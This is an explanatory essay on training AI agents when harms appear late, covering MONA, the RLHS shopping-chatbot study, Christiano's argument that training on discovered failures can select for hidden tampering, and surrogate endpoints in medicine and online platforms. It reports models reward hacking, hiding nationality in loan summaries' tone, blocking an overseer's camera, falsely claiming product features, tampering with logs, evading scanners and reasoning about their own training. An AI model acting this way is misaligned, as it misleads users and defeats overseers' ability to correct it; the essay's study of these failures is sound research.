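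Gans's argument for an early start depends on harm becoming visible in the first period. If it becomes visible only later, early use carries the risk without providing the information. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) account for this by modeling evidence as dependent on both the scale of use and the passage of time. Some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, so expanding faster does not reveal them sooner. They recommend that the regulator limit how fast use may grow and adjust that limit as evidence arrives.

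When harms appear late, this favours a small, long trial over a large, short one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes the related point that a company adopting AI can learn something from a limited pilot without committing fully, whereas waiting keeps its options open but teaches it nothing about its own use of the technology.

A pilot can be too small to reveal a rare harm. Suppose the refund shop gives a new agent 1% of its requests, or 365 a year, and one decision in 1,000 causes a serious harm. Even if the shop waits until every outcome is known, there is a 69% chance that the year's decisions include no such harm. With 10% of requests, the chance falls to 2.6%, but ten times as many customers bear the risk. A small pilot limits the damage only if the harm doesn't spread beyond it. A leaked password, or a faulty pattern that other agents copy, can do as much damage when the agent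 handles 1% of requests as when it handles all of them.

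## Choosing between predicted and observed consequences as the reward

A small pilot limits the damage while nobody knows the outcome, but the agent still has to learn from something in the meantime. A developer can reward an action based on a prediction of its consequences (*foresight grading*), or wait until somebody has observed or simulated them (*hindsight grading*). The developer can also train the agent on other tasks that give quick results, and hope that the good behaviour carries over.

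### The argument for predicting

Rohin Shah argued for foresight grading because nobody can wait 100 years to give an agent feedback on one action, so somebody has to predict the long-term effects. If the agent predicts them in pursuit of a goal it has learned, people have to trust that they would approve of that goal. Shah knew of no good way to verify that they would, so he wanted the overseer to make the prediction, with the agent's help if necessary.

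Shah was answering the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who considered it a serious handicap to score actions before their consequences are known. The overseer has to foresee every mechanism she wants the agent to learn, so she may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. The developers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, only had to recognise a won game. Ngo thought that having to score each move on its merits would have set the project back by years or decades. Similarly, an overseer who grades an email by foresight has to judge it before she can read the reply. Shah proposed making the overseer stronger than the agent, for example by having AI models debate the action in front of her.

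Shah also expected mistakes in foresight grading to do less harm. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to go round in circles because hitting targets earned it points. A person scoring each turn of the boat would not have approved of this. A small error in a scoring rule can make a disastrous plan score highest, while slightly misjudging a single turn usually just makes that turn slightly worse.

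Ngo doubted that this difference comes from the method itself. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. An agent that tries to maximise the sum of all its future rewards will choose the same actions if each one earns

R = M(s, a) − max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions available next. If the approval is 10 and the best approval available next is 8, the action earns 2 now and the agent can expect 8 later, which again makes 10. Every scheme of far-sighted approval therefore has an equivalent in ordinary rewards, and it can encourage the same long-term plans.

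He also described a dilemma for the overseer of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If she predicts it in detail, the propaganda may persuade her too. If she doesn't, she cannot tell whether the novel will sell. Shah accepted that short-sighted training need not produce an agent that thinks only about the short term, but he still believed that people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards for outcomes.

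### Training one step at a time

Shah later worked on an experimental test of this idea, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses mainly on hacks that take several steps, where an early action looks harmless but prepares a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward, gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

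r[i] + γr[i+1] + γ²r[i+2] + …

where r[i] is the reward at step i and γ is a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards and adds the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

r[i] + approval[i].

The agent can still act in ways that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they should.

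In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests for a program and then writing the program. A second model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, and it counted ten times as much as the test score. Suppose that trivial and thorough tests both earn the full test score of 0.1, and that the program passes 95% of the trivial tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the trivial tests with 1.05 and the thorough tests with 0.70, so Gemini learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so Gemini has no reason to prefer the trivial ones.

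The experiment's results matched this calculation. Ordinary training produced a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests, while MONA produced better programs with a lower measured reward. Both methods used the same scores, and both agents tried the trick during training.

In a second experiment, the same model was asked to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The correct answers in the invented data always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow in only 70% of cases. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the agent still scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses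 of $61,113 as having a very low ratio of debt to income, but warned that an English teacher with the same figures had very little income left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's results became much worse, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in, so the intended reward is for one box. An agent that plans far enough ahead can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of later reward the agent considered. With one step, as in MONA, it pushed in a single box as intended, and with many steps it blocked the camera. When they added errors to the overseer's predictions, the agent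 needed to look further ahead to do the task at all. Even with large errors, though, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

These three settings are deliberately simple, and two involve only two steps. They show that removing credit for later rewards can prevent a trick the overseer would not have noticed, but they provide little evidence about whether an overseer can predict an action's effects a year later. MONA does not correct an overseer's systematic errors, such as the refund overseer's failure to account for customers who stay away.

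MONA also does not prevent a trick that fits into one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise choosing the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. If an agent works for 12 hours to produce a paper and the whole paper counts as one step, the agent could spend those 12 hours planning towards a result that merely looks good.

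### The cost of understandable plans

An agent that follows only plans its overseer can understand will miss good plans that are too hard for the overseer to understand. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move (move 37) that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would rarely, if ever, find such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it beforehand.

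The agent can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action is the true expected result of taking that action and then letting an expert finish the task. An agent that always picks the action with the highest approval does at least as well as the expert from any starting point, because the expert sometimes picks a worse one. This theorem assumes perfect approval, but it shows why judging actions can achieve more than copying a person. The approval here also resembles Christiano's U, which values an action assuming that an aligned AI makes all later decisions.

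In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, which they thought did limited harm that people could still correct. For a particular deployment, measured detection times matter more than this general advice. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one case of unauthorised access, so its staff could not have corrected that behaviour sooner.

The method's safety depends on where the approval comes from. The table lists sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe, following Farquhar and colleagues' ranking.

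| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step | Limits the agent to plans that she could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | She may be wrong about what the step leads to |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a market in which people bet on the result | The forecaster may notice a trick, expect it to succeed and not mention it |
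| Finishes the task herself in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can use any trick that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to the fourth row in the loan task. A fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the result served as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the copy responded to it. This partly supports Ngo, since a prediction that follows the agent's output in enough detail can bring back the trick the method was meant to prevent.

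### When the overseer believes the AI

The main evidence against naive foresight grading comes from an experiment on shopping advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on the ratings customers gave at the end of a conversation, before using what they bought. Such a rating is partly a prediction, because a satisfied customer expects the product to be good. That expectation is based mostly on the chatbot's own claims.

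Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose among three products or buy nothing. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing had a utility of 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement had −1. For a product that met the requirement, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, a customer who paid $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one was $800 got a utility of 0.8.

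The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and chose the conversation it preferred from each pair. Each task had 10,000 such comparisons for training. As Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings in the shopping task, its ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, meaning that by the end the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Llama-3-8B's immediate ratings also rose while utility fell when it recommended restaurants or university courses.

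Liang and colleagues then had the judge compare the conversations only after a model had simulated the outcome of the simulated customer's decision, such as whether the television met the requirement. Ratings and utility now rose together, and the chatbot told the customer when no product was suitable.

The difference between the two methods is in whose beliefs determine the expected utility:

foresight value = E[U | the customer's beliefs after the conversation]

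hindsight value = E[U | the simulator's beliefs, formed without the conversation].

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic, but it can't raise the hindsight value this way because the simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims. The simulator may still be wrong, but Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to make it less accurate.

That removes the agent's incentive to create errors, but it can still exploit existing ones, such as a simulator's assumption that refused customers always come back.

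To check the results with people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants for ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and ten used one trained on simulated outcomes. Participants rated the service after making their decision, and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
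|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings differ by 0.05, well within chance for groups of this size. A company that looked only at those ratings would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility, so they did not help identify which conversations had gone wrong.

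This is good evidence that training on a customer's immediate impression can make the impression worthless. The evidence for the fix is narrower. The training data came from language-model judges, the chatbots were small by current standards, and the human study used a fixed set of prewritten answers. The main consequence could also be checked against a table. Whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier to simulate than whether a customer will still shop there in five years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations.

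### Who makes the prediction

Farquhar and colleagues warn against scores that depend on outcomes, while Liang and colleagues recommend them, but the two experiments concern different mistakes. In the shopping task, one false statement was enough to earn a good rating, and Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that MONA prevents single-step tricks. In the loan task, the trick needed two steps, and scoring the outcome gave the first step credit for the second.

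The results also depend on who makes the prediction and what they have read. The chatbot had just persuaded the person who rated its shopping advice, but it could not influence the simulator's prediction because the simulator had not seen the conversation. In the loan task, the agent could influence the prediction because the fixed copy of the model read the agent's summary and responded to its tone.

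The choice of which outcome to reward also matters. The customer wants a television that meets their requirement, so it does no harm if the chatbot learns to bring that about. In the invented loan data, rewarding correct decisions meant rewarding the use of nationality, which the designers had forbidden. A perfect simulator would not have helped, because decisions based on nationality actually produced the rewarded result.

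This suggests that a foresight grader should judge the agent's action separately from its arguments. The refund shop's overseer could score each decision from the customer's claim and photographs, without reading the agent's explanation. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain itself before it receives approval, but warn that this makes the overseer easier to mislead. If the overseer does read the explanations, the shop can measure their effect by having a second person score a random sample without them. If decisions score higher when the explanation is visible, but turn out no better when the bank's notices arrive, the explanations are distorting the scores.

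This separation isn't always possible. A reviewer has to read the program a coding agent wrote, and the program may contain something designed to reassure her. She can still ignore the agent's description of the program and run tests the agent didn't write.

### Training on failures found late

The developer can instead wait for failures to appear and train on those, which avoids relying on anyone's prediction. For the refund shop, this would mean training on the bank's notices. Besides the delay, this approach has a less obvious danger, which Christiano pointed out in 2022.

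Christiano's example is an AI that writes code for a business. The company could have reviewers judge the code without running it, or it could run the code and reward the AI for what users report in the first hour. The company learns more by running the code, especially when the AI writes better code than the reviewers do. But the AI is then rewarded for anything that makes the first hour look good, including code that alters the logs, discards complaints or misleads users. Christiano gave a 40% chance, which he called a wild guess, that such tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques.

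The company would discover some of this tampering later, perhaps by talking to users through another channel or noticing that they had stopped coming back. It could then label those incidents as bad and train on them, which would quickly stop that behaviour. However, the AI could fit those labels equally well by learning not to tamper or by learning not to tamper in any way that the company would later discover.

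An AI that learned the second lesson would plan further ahead than its task required. The company wanted good code this afternoon, but the AI would also consider what an auditor might find next year. If the company then lengthens its checks and trains on the results, the same choice arises again over a longer period. Christiano fears that this process would eventually leave only failures that nobody can correct.

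He compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the intended rule. It can happen even if nobody trains on the late incidents directly, because discarding badly behaved models is also a form of selection. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 80 tamper carelessly, 15 do not tamper, and 5 tamper only where nobody will find out. The company discards the 90% of careless tamperers that late checks catch. Of the remaining 28 models, 5 tamper secretly, or 18%. After a second round, that share is 24%, while the share that tamper carelessly has fallen from 80% to 4%. In the company's records, the problem looks nearly solved, but the checks have not removed any secret tamperers. If secret tampering also earns a better score in the first hour, further training will favour it over honesty.

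One reader objected that this requires businesses to ignore the problem Christiano describes. Even a superhuman AI would have difficulty hiding every trace of tampering, so some of the damage should become visible and alarm people. The reader compared using a misaligned AI to employing a dishonest accountant, since the employer suffers much of the harm and so has good reason to prevent it, even at some expense. With climate change, by contrast, the people who emit carbon dioxide suffer almost none of the harm. Another participant expected most of the harm from misaligned AI to fall on society, because each company could use a standard training method to remove its immediate problem without fixing the cause.

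Christiano agreed that dangerous tampering would almost certainly hurt profits and cause annoyance. He did not think AI systems would be very good at hiding it until training made them so. But when incidents are common enough to affect profits, a company can usually stop them with a little more training, without solving the underlying problem. He expected companies to adopt a proper solution if it were fairly easy, and otherwise to feel strong pressure to train away the visible incidents, partly because competitors would do the same.

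The objection is therefore a convincing argument that companies will react, but it leaves open what the AI will learn from their reaction. Christiano thought that experiments could probably answer this. One way is to keep some methods of detecting faults out of training, as a statistician holds out data for testing. Suppose that customer complaints reveal 40 faults per 10,000 decisions and an outside audit reveals 20. After the company trains the AI only on the complaints, they reveal 4. If the audit now finds 2, the AI has probably improved in general, but if it still finds 18, the AI has mostly learned to avoid complaints.

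Training on a late outcome is safer when the agent cannot influence whether anyone discovers it. Customers and banks start payment disputes without going through the refund agent, so the agent can reduce them only by approving fewer fraudulent claims or by refusing more claims of every kind. Complaints sent through the agent's chat window are a worse training signal, because the agent could discourage customers from making them.

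### Evidence that models consider their training

In Christiano's mechanism, trial and error could favour well-hidden behaviour even if the model does not reason about its training. Such reasoning could make the behaviour easier for a model to find, and there is now some evidence that models reason about their training.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally considers that developers may train on its outputs and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model sometimes takes this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to produce such reasoning, and the test scenarios did not mention training or future models.

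In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, which is nearly the opposite of hiding a failure. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and avoid correction. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, and they urge developers who find it to disclose it. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A late check would also be less informative if the agent could recognise it as a test.

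Neither observation shows that training on late failures causes models to hide them, and the loan experiment doesn't clearly show this either. The monitor rarely caught the agent mentioning nationality, so the agent could learn little from the penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone of the summary. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the experiment. A model can therefore learn to hide information without being punished for disclosing it.

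Farquhar and colleagues still warn against training on a weak monitor, which they compare to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic. Their example is an agent that has to make money online and discovers that it can send malicious software by email. A basic scanner would catch the first attempts. An agent trained to avoid the scanner's alarms might learn to compress the software so that the scanner no longer recognises it. An agent trained with MONA would not learn this, because compressing the software would not make its plan look better to the overseer.

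### Tracing a late harm to a decision

To train on a late failure, a company also has to know which decision caused it. Some late outcomes can be traced to a single decision, as with the bank's notices and the open payroll page. Many other harms show up only in a total, such as a year's profit or the number of returning customers.

Suppose an agent's curt refusals of claims cost a shop $5,000 a year in lost customers, and the shop's profit varies by about $50,000 a year for unrelated reasons. Detecting the effect with reasonable confidence would require about 1,600 years of results, half with the curt refusals and half without. A chain of 1,600 similar shops could collect these in a year, but a single shop could never detect the effect from its profits, although it might learn something by following individual customers.

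An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm faces the same problem when only the final result earns a reward. It gives every earlier decision some of the credit or blame, and relies on many repetitions to average out the mistakes. Ngo's preference for observed outcomes assumes that agents become good at assigning this credit, and he said he would find short-sighted training more competitive if they did not. He expected most training on outcomes to take place in simulations, where repetition is easy. A company that waits two years for each result will get very few repetitions.

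The overseer can instead wait for the result, read the whole record and score each decision separately. One case may be enough, because she can understand how the harm came about. Ngo calls this arrangement "semi-myopia". It makes the overseer's work easier, but the agent's earlier actions may have influenced what she now sees and believes, which is a risk that foresight grading was supposed to reduce.

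The overseer can sometimes test her explanation. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality and reran the decision. Engineers can restore the missing permission check in a copy of the payroll program and see whether the page stays closed. But nobody can replay a customer's year to see what a politer refusal would have changed, so for that kind of harm the overseer has only her judgement or a comparison between groups.

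If someone blames the wrong decision for a bad result, training will discourage something harmless and leave the cause in place. Farquhar and colleagues expect that people will eventually face agents whose behaviour has bad results, and be unable to tell where things went wrong or even that anything did. They add that fixing a fault after the event works only if the designers can also make the correction without breaking the agent and replace the running version before serious damage occurs.

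### Training on tasks with quick results

The remaining option is to train an agent on many tasks that all take minutes or days, and then use it for work whose results take years. People learn this way to some extent. A new employee who is given a clear explanation can often do an unfamiliar job sensibly without first seeing how years of similar decisions turned out.

Ngo argued for this approach in an earlier exchange with Christiano. He expected developers to train AI systems to follow a wide range of instructions, and thought this habit would carry over to longer tasks. Following instructions is much the same whether a task takes an hour or a year, so short tasks can provide plenty of examples. A narrower goal would carry over less reliably. For example, reducing the number of crimes reported in the next ten minutes has little to do with reducing it over the next ten years, so it would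 be hard to predict how an agent trained on the first would approach the second.

Ngo also distinguished the quick measurements that developers use in training from the more laborious ones they use to judge a deployed system. Thousands of people might spend years studying the effects of an important AI system, which would be impossible for each training example. An agent that has never trained on those studies has had no chance to learn to fool them. Ngo acknowledged that developers would keep the systems that did well in such studies, but he considered this a weak influence because selection over years is so slow. Early in training, the agent also sees people's instructions and is still bad at deceiving people, so he thought it more likely to learn to follow the instructions than to learn to appear to follow them.

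Christiano thought an agent could just as naturally learn a different lesson, to do whatever the person giving the instruction would rate highly. Such an agent would do at least as well in training, and better wherever a person can be fooled. It would also do well on longer tasks as long as people kept checking. A year of good results would therefore not show which lesson the agent had learned.

He expected the gap between measurements that are easy to obtain and those that are hard to obtain to be smaller than Ngo did. A company might collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans and train on those, and it would in any case look for training methods that do well in long evaluations. Training on tasks that last from one second to one month already covers a more than two-million-fold range of durations, while going from one month to two years adds only a factor of 24. An agent that has learned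 to pursue high ratings on tasks of up to a month could plausibly do so on tasks of up to two years.

They agreed that the answer depends on how AI systems generalise, which neither could settle by argument. Christiano's rough personal estimate was that the chance of a good result is at least 25% or 50% if people really try, and at most 50% or 75%. Even 75% is far too low for a deployment where a failure would be permanent.

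The shopping experiment provides a little evidence that behaviour carries over between subjects. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations and tested it on unrelated questions. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better, the original model scored 0.44 on average. The version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the version trained on simulated outcomes scored 0.50, so the honesty it learned from shopping conversations apparently helped on other subjects. But those tests, like the shopping conversations, gave immediate results, so they provide no evidence about work that takes years.

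Ngo's distinction also gives a developer a reason not to train on every late outcome. Training on a measurement makes it weaker evidence of how the agent behaves. The refund shop could train on the overseer's nightly scores and most of the bank's notices, and keep a random tenth for checking. Those held-out notices would test whether the agent has learned about fraud in general, but they would not expose an agent that had learned to avoid disputes by turning away honest customers. To detect that, the shop would also need a different measure that it never uses in training, such as how many refused customers buy again within a year.

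## Testing early signals that stand in for a late outcome

The bank's notices take up to 90 days and repeat purchases up to a year, but the shop can see some things much sooner, such as whether a customer complains within a week. An *early signal*, which statisticians call a surrogate, is something measured soon after an action and used in place of the late outcome. Like the overseer's nightly score, it is a kind of prediction, but it is based on records of how earlier cases turned out. Training on it is safe only if the link between signal and outcome still holds for the agent's new decisions.

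### When an early signal shortens the delay

Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) study a learner in *Delayed Bandits* that chooses one of K actions in each of T rounds. The action immediately leads to one of S possible states, and the state leads to a loss between 0 and 1, which the learner sees d rounds later. In the shop, the action is to approve or refuse, the state could be a category of customer behaviour that day, and the loss depends on what the bank later reports.

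The best achievable regret depends on the link from state to loss. If this link can change arbitrarily, the regret is about

√((K + d)T),

which is no better than without the early signal. If each state always has the same average loss, the regret is about

√((K + min(S, d))T),

where min(S, d) is the smaller of the number of states and the delay. Both formulas leave out logarithmic factors. With 10 actions, 20 states and a delay of 900 rounds, K + d is 910 and K + min(S, d) is 30. A stable link therefore cuts the long-run regret by a factor of √(910/30), or about 5.5, and an unstable link gives no gain.

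The link from action to state can change without affecting these rates. For example, fraudsters may send different claims every month, while a customer who changes the delivery address twice in one day remains as likely to be a fraudster in December as in June.

The algorithm keeps a list of the losses that have followed each state. When a decision leads to a state with at least d recorded losses, it estimates that state's average loss, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and passes the result to an ordinary learner as if it were the real loss. If the list is shorter, the algorithm waits for the real loss. With too many states, the lists fill slowly and the estimates are poor. In an experiment with eight actions and a delay of 100 rounds, the algorithm's advantage over always waiting shrank as the number of states rose from 4 to 12.

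Learning what each state means adds about d√S to the regret, and Esposito and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this addition. In the example, it is about 4,000, which equals the main term after 540,000 rounds. The gain is then only a factor of about 2.75. For the shop, with 20 categories and a delay of 9,000 decisions, the guarantee for the first five years would be no better than the one for waiting for the bank. Old records for each category could shorten this period if they still describe today's customers.

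The model also assumes that the loss depends only on the state, not on the action that led to it. If a customer makes no complaint, for example, later sales must not depend on whether the agent approved or refused the claim.

### Combining several signals

Economists need the same assumption when they evaluate programmes whose effects take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one prediction of the late outcome. They use two sets of records. The older set contains people's early signals s, background facts x and late outcome Y, but need not show who took part in the programme. The newer set comes from an experiment that has produced early signals but no late outcomes yet. The older records give the *surrogate index*,

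μ(s, x) = E[Y | s, x],

the average late outcome for people with those signals and that background. The researchers then calculate the index for everybody in the experiment:

estimated effect = average μ with the programme − average μ without it.

For example, if each return visit in the first month predicts $30 of later sales, and a new refund agent brings 5 more visits per 100 customers, the estimated effect is $1.50 per customer.

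The estimate is correct under three conditions. Assignment to the programme must be random, or depend only on the background facts. Under *surrogacy*, the programme must affect the outcome only through the signals, so that, given s and x, knowing who took part does not help to predict Y. Under *comparability*, the signals must predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records.

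Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, for which they had nine years of results. In Riverside, one of four locations, random assignment to the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set Riverside's late results aside, built the index from the other three locations and tried to recover the 6.4-point effect from early data.

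| Early data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 6 years | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

The programme's effect faded over time, so anyone who assumed after 18 months that it would last would have overestimated it by more than 80%. The index was almost right at 18 months, more than seven years before the full results. But at three months it was far too low, with a standard error of only 0.3 points. The standard error measures chance variation in the data, not the risk that the signals miss part of the effect. Without the late results, nobody could have known from these figures how many months of data were enough.

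Athey and colleagues used the late results to test both conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy passed, because after 18 months of signals, knowing who had taken part barely improved the prediction. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside later worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same signals and background. The estimate was still close, so a small violation may do little harm. Giving up either condition entirely leaves almost no information. Without surrogacy, the true effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to 12.4 points, and without comparability, from −7.6 to 19.4. Testing the conditions requires a single set of records that contains both the programme and the late outcome, which people who need an early signal usually don't have.

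### The heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they also save lives. Each patient first tried the drugs, and at least one suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers then randomly assigned only those patients to either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. They had therefore already confirmed that the early signal improved in each of these patients.

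Journal Watch gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers had already stopped this part of the trial.

Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe a possible mechanism. The drugs slow the electrical impulse that makes the heart contract, which may let the impulse circle back and excite the same tissue again. A third drug in the trial, moricizine, gave similar results. Researchers also stopped a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a different channel in heart cells, after 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

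A treatment can make the outcome worse even though it improves an early signal and a better signal is associated with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

The treatment may do harm in a way that doesn't affect the signal. Suppose the drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by suppressing extra heartbeats but causes 58 by slowing the heart's electrical impulse. The net effect is 48 more deaths per 1,000, roughly the difference in the trial, but a doctor who measures only the extra beats sees only the benefit.

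The signal may instead predict the outcome only because both have a common cause. People with plenty of free time use an online service more this week and are also more likely to stay for a year, but a change that keeps everybody online longer this week does not give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a forecast based on this correlation will overestimate the change's long-term benefit, and that engagement can even rise while retention falls. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) also stresses that a strong correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a signal a reliable substitute for it.

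The treatment may also improve the signal in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose that, out of every 100 customers, a new chat script gains good ratings from 30 one-time buyers but loses them from 10 regulars. Good ratings rise by 20. If the one-time buyers were never going to return and the 10 regulars now leave, the shop ends up with 10 fewer returning customers.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends asking about each of these possibilities before relying on a signal, using three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele. The answers are a matter of judgement. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives formal conditions that together rule out the paradox:

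- with or without the treatment, a better signal goes with a better outcome;
- the treatment makes every high value of the signal at least as likely as before;
- among people with the same signal, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

The heart drugs probably violated the last condition, which, like surrogacy, nobody can check without late outcomes from people who have had the treatment.

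A signal that fails in one group may still work in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied the trial's result from heart-attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

### Early signals on online platforms

Spotify uses early data to recommend new podcasts. It wants to recommend shows that people will keep listening to, which it measures by how many days they listen in the 60 days after discovering a show. A system that waits for this result learns nothing about a new show for two months. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from older podcasts how listening in the first days relates to listening later. It forecasts the 60-day result for a new show and updates the forecast as each listener's 60 days pass.

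In simulations with real listening data, the choice of early signal mattered a great deal. A system that used only whether listeners came back the next day kept making poor recommendations, even after a system that waited 60 days had started to improve. The updated forecast did almost as well as a hypothetical system that had all 60 days of data immediately. Without what it had learned from older podcasts, it did about as badly as the system that waited.

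Spotify then tested the forecasts on hundreds of millions of users over two months, against its existing method, which waited the full 60 days. The new method led to over 50% more listening days per recommendation for recently released podcasts and 7% more across all podcasts, although users discovered slightly fewer shows per recommendation. A company that judged the method by discoveries alone might have rejected it. Spotify now uses it for all listeners.

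This is a favourable case for an early signal because the first days of listening are part of the 60-day total, unlike a customer's first-week silence as a signal of next year's sales. The 60-day total is itself only a stand-in for whether listeners benefit from the podcasts.

Evidence from other companies is mostly encouraging too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that a change's short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. In a review of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so at the same rate, at least 500 decisions a year would differ from those made after two months. That is tolerable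 if each decision is minor and the company can reverse it.

The exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook stopped using some quality rules, including rules against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. A system trained on the first month's activity would have learned to remove the rules in both cases.

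The workshop's evidence also has gaps. Companies usually stop experiments that go badly at the start, so they have few long-term records of harmful changes. Short experiments also over-represent the most active users and miss people who rarely visit. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

### When training targets the signal

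In the heart trial, researchers chose the drugs and then measured the signal. An agent in training instead tries many behaviors, and training reinforces whichever ones raise the signal. Some of these behaviors may have been too rare in the old records to affect the estimated link between the signal and the outcome.

Suppose that 80% of refused customers make no complaint within a week. Of these quiet customers, 80% buy again within a year, compared with 30% of those who complain, so 70% of all refused customers buy again. In a few cases, staff told the customer that a manager would review the decision in ten days. An agent trained to avoid complaints in the first week learns to send this message to everyone. Customers now wait for the review before they complain, so nearly all are quiet in the first week, and the share that the index predicts will buy again rises from 70% to 80%. But they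 still haven't received a refund, and the wait annoys some of them further, so the share who actually buy again falls from 70% to 65%.

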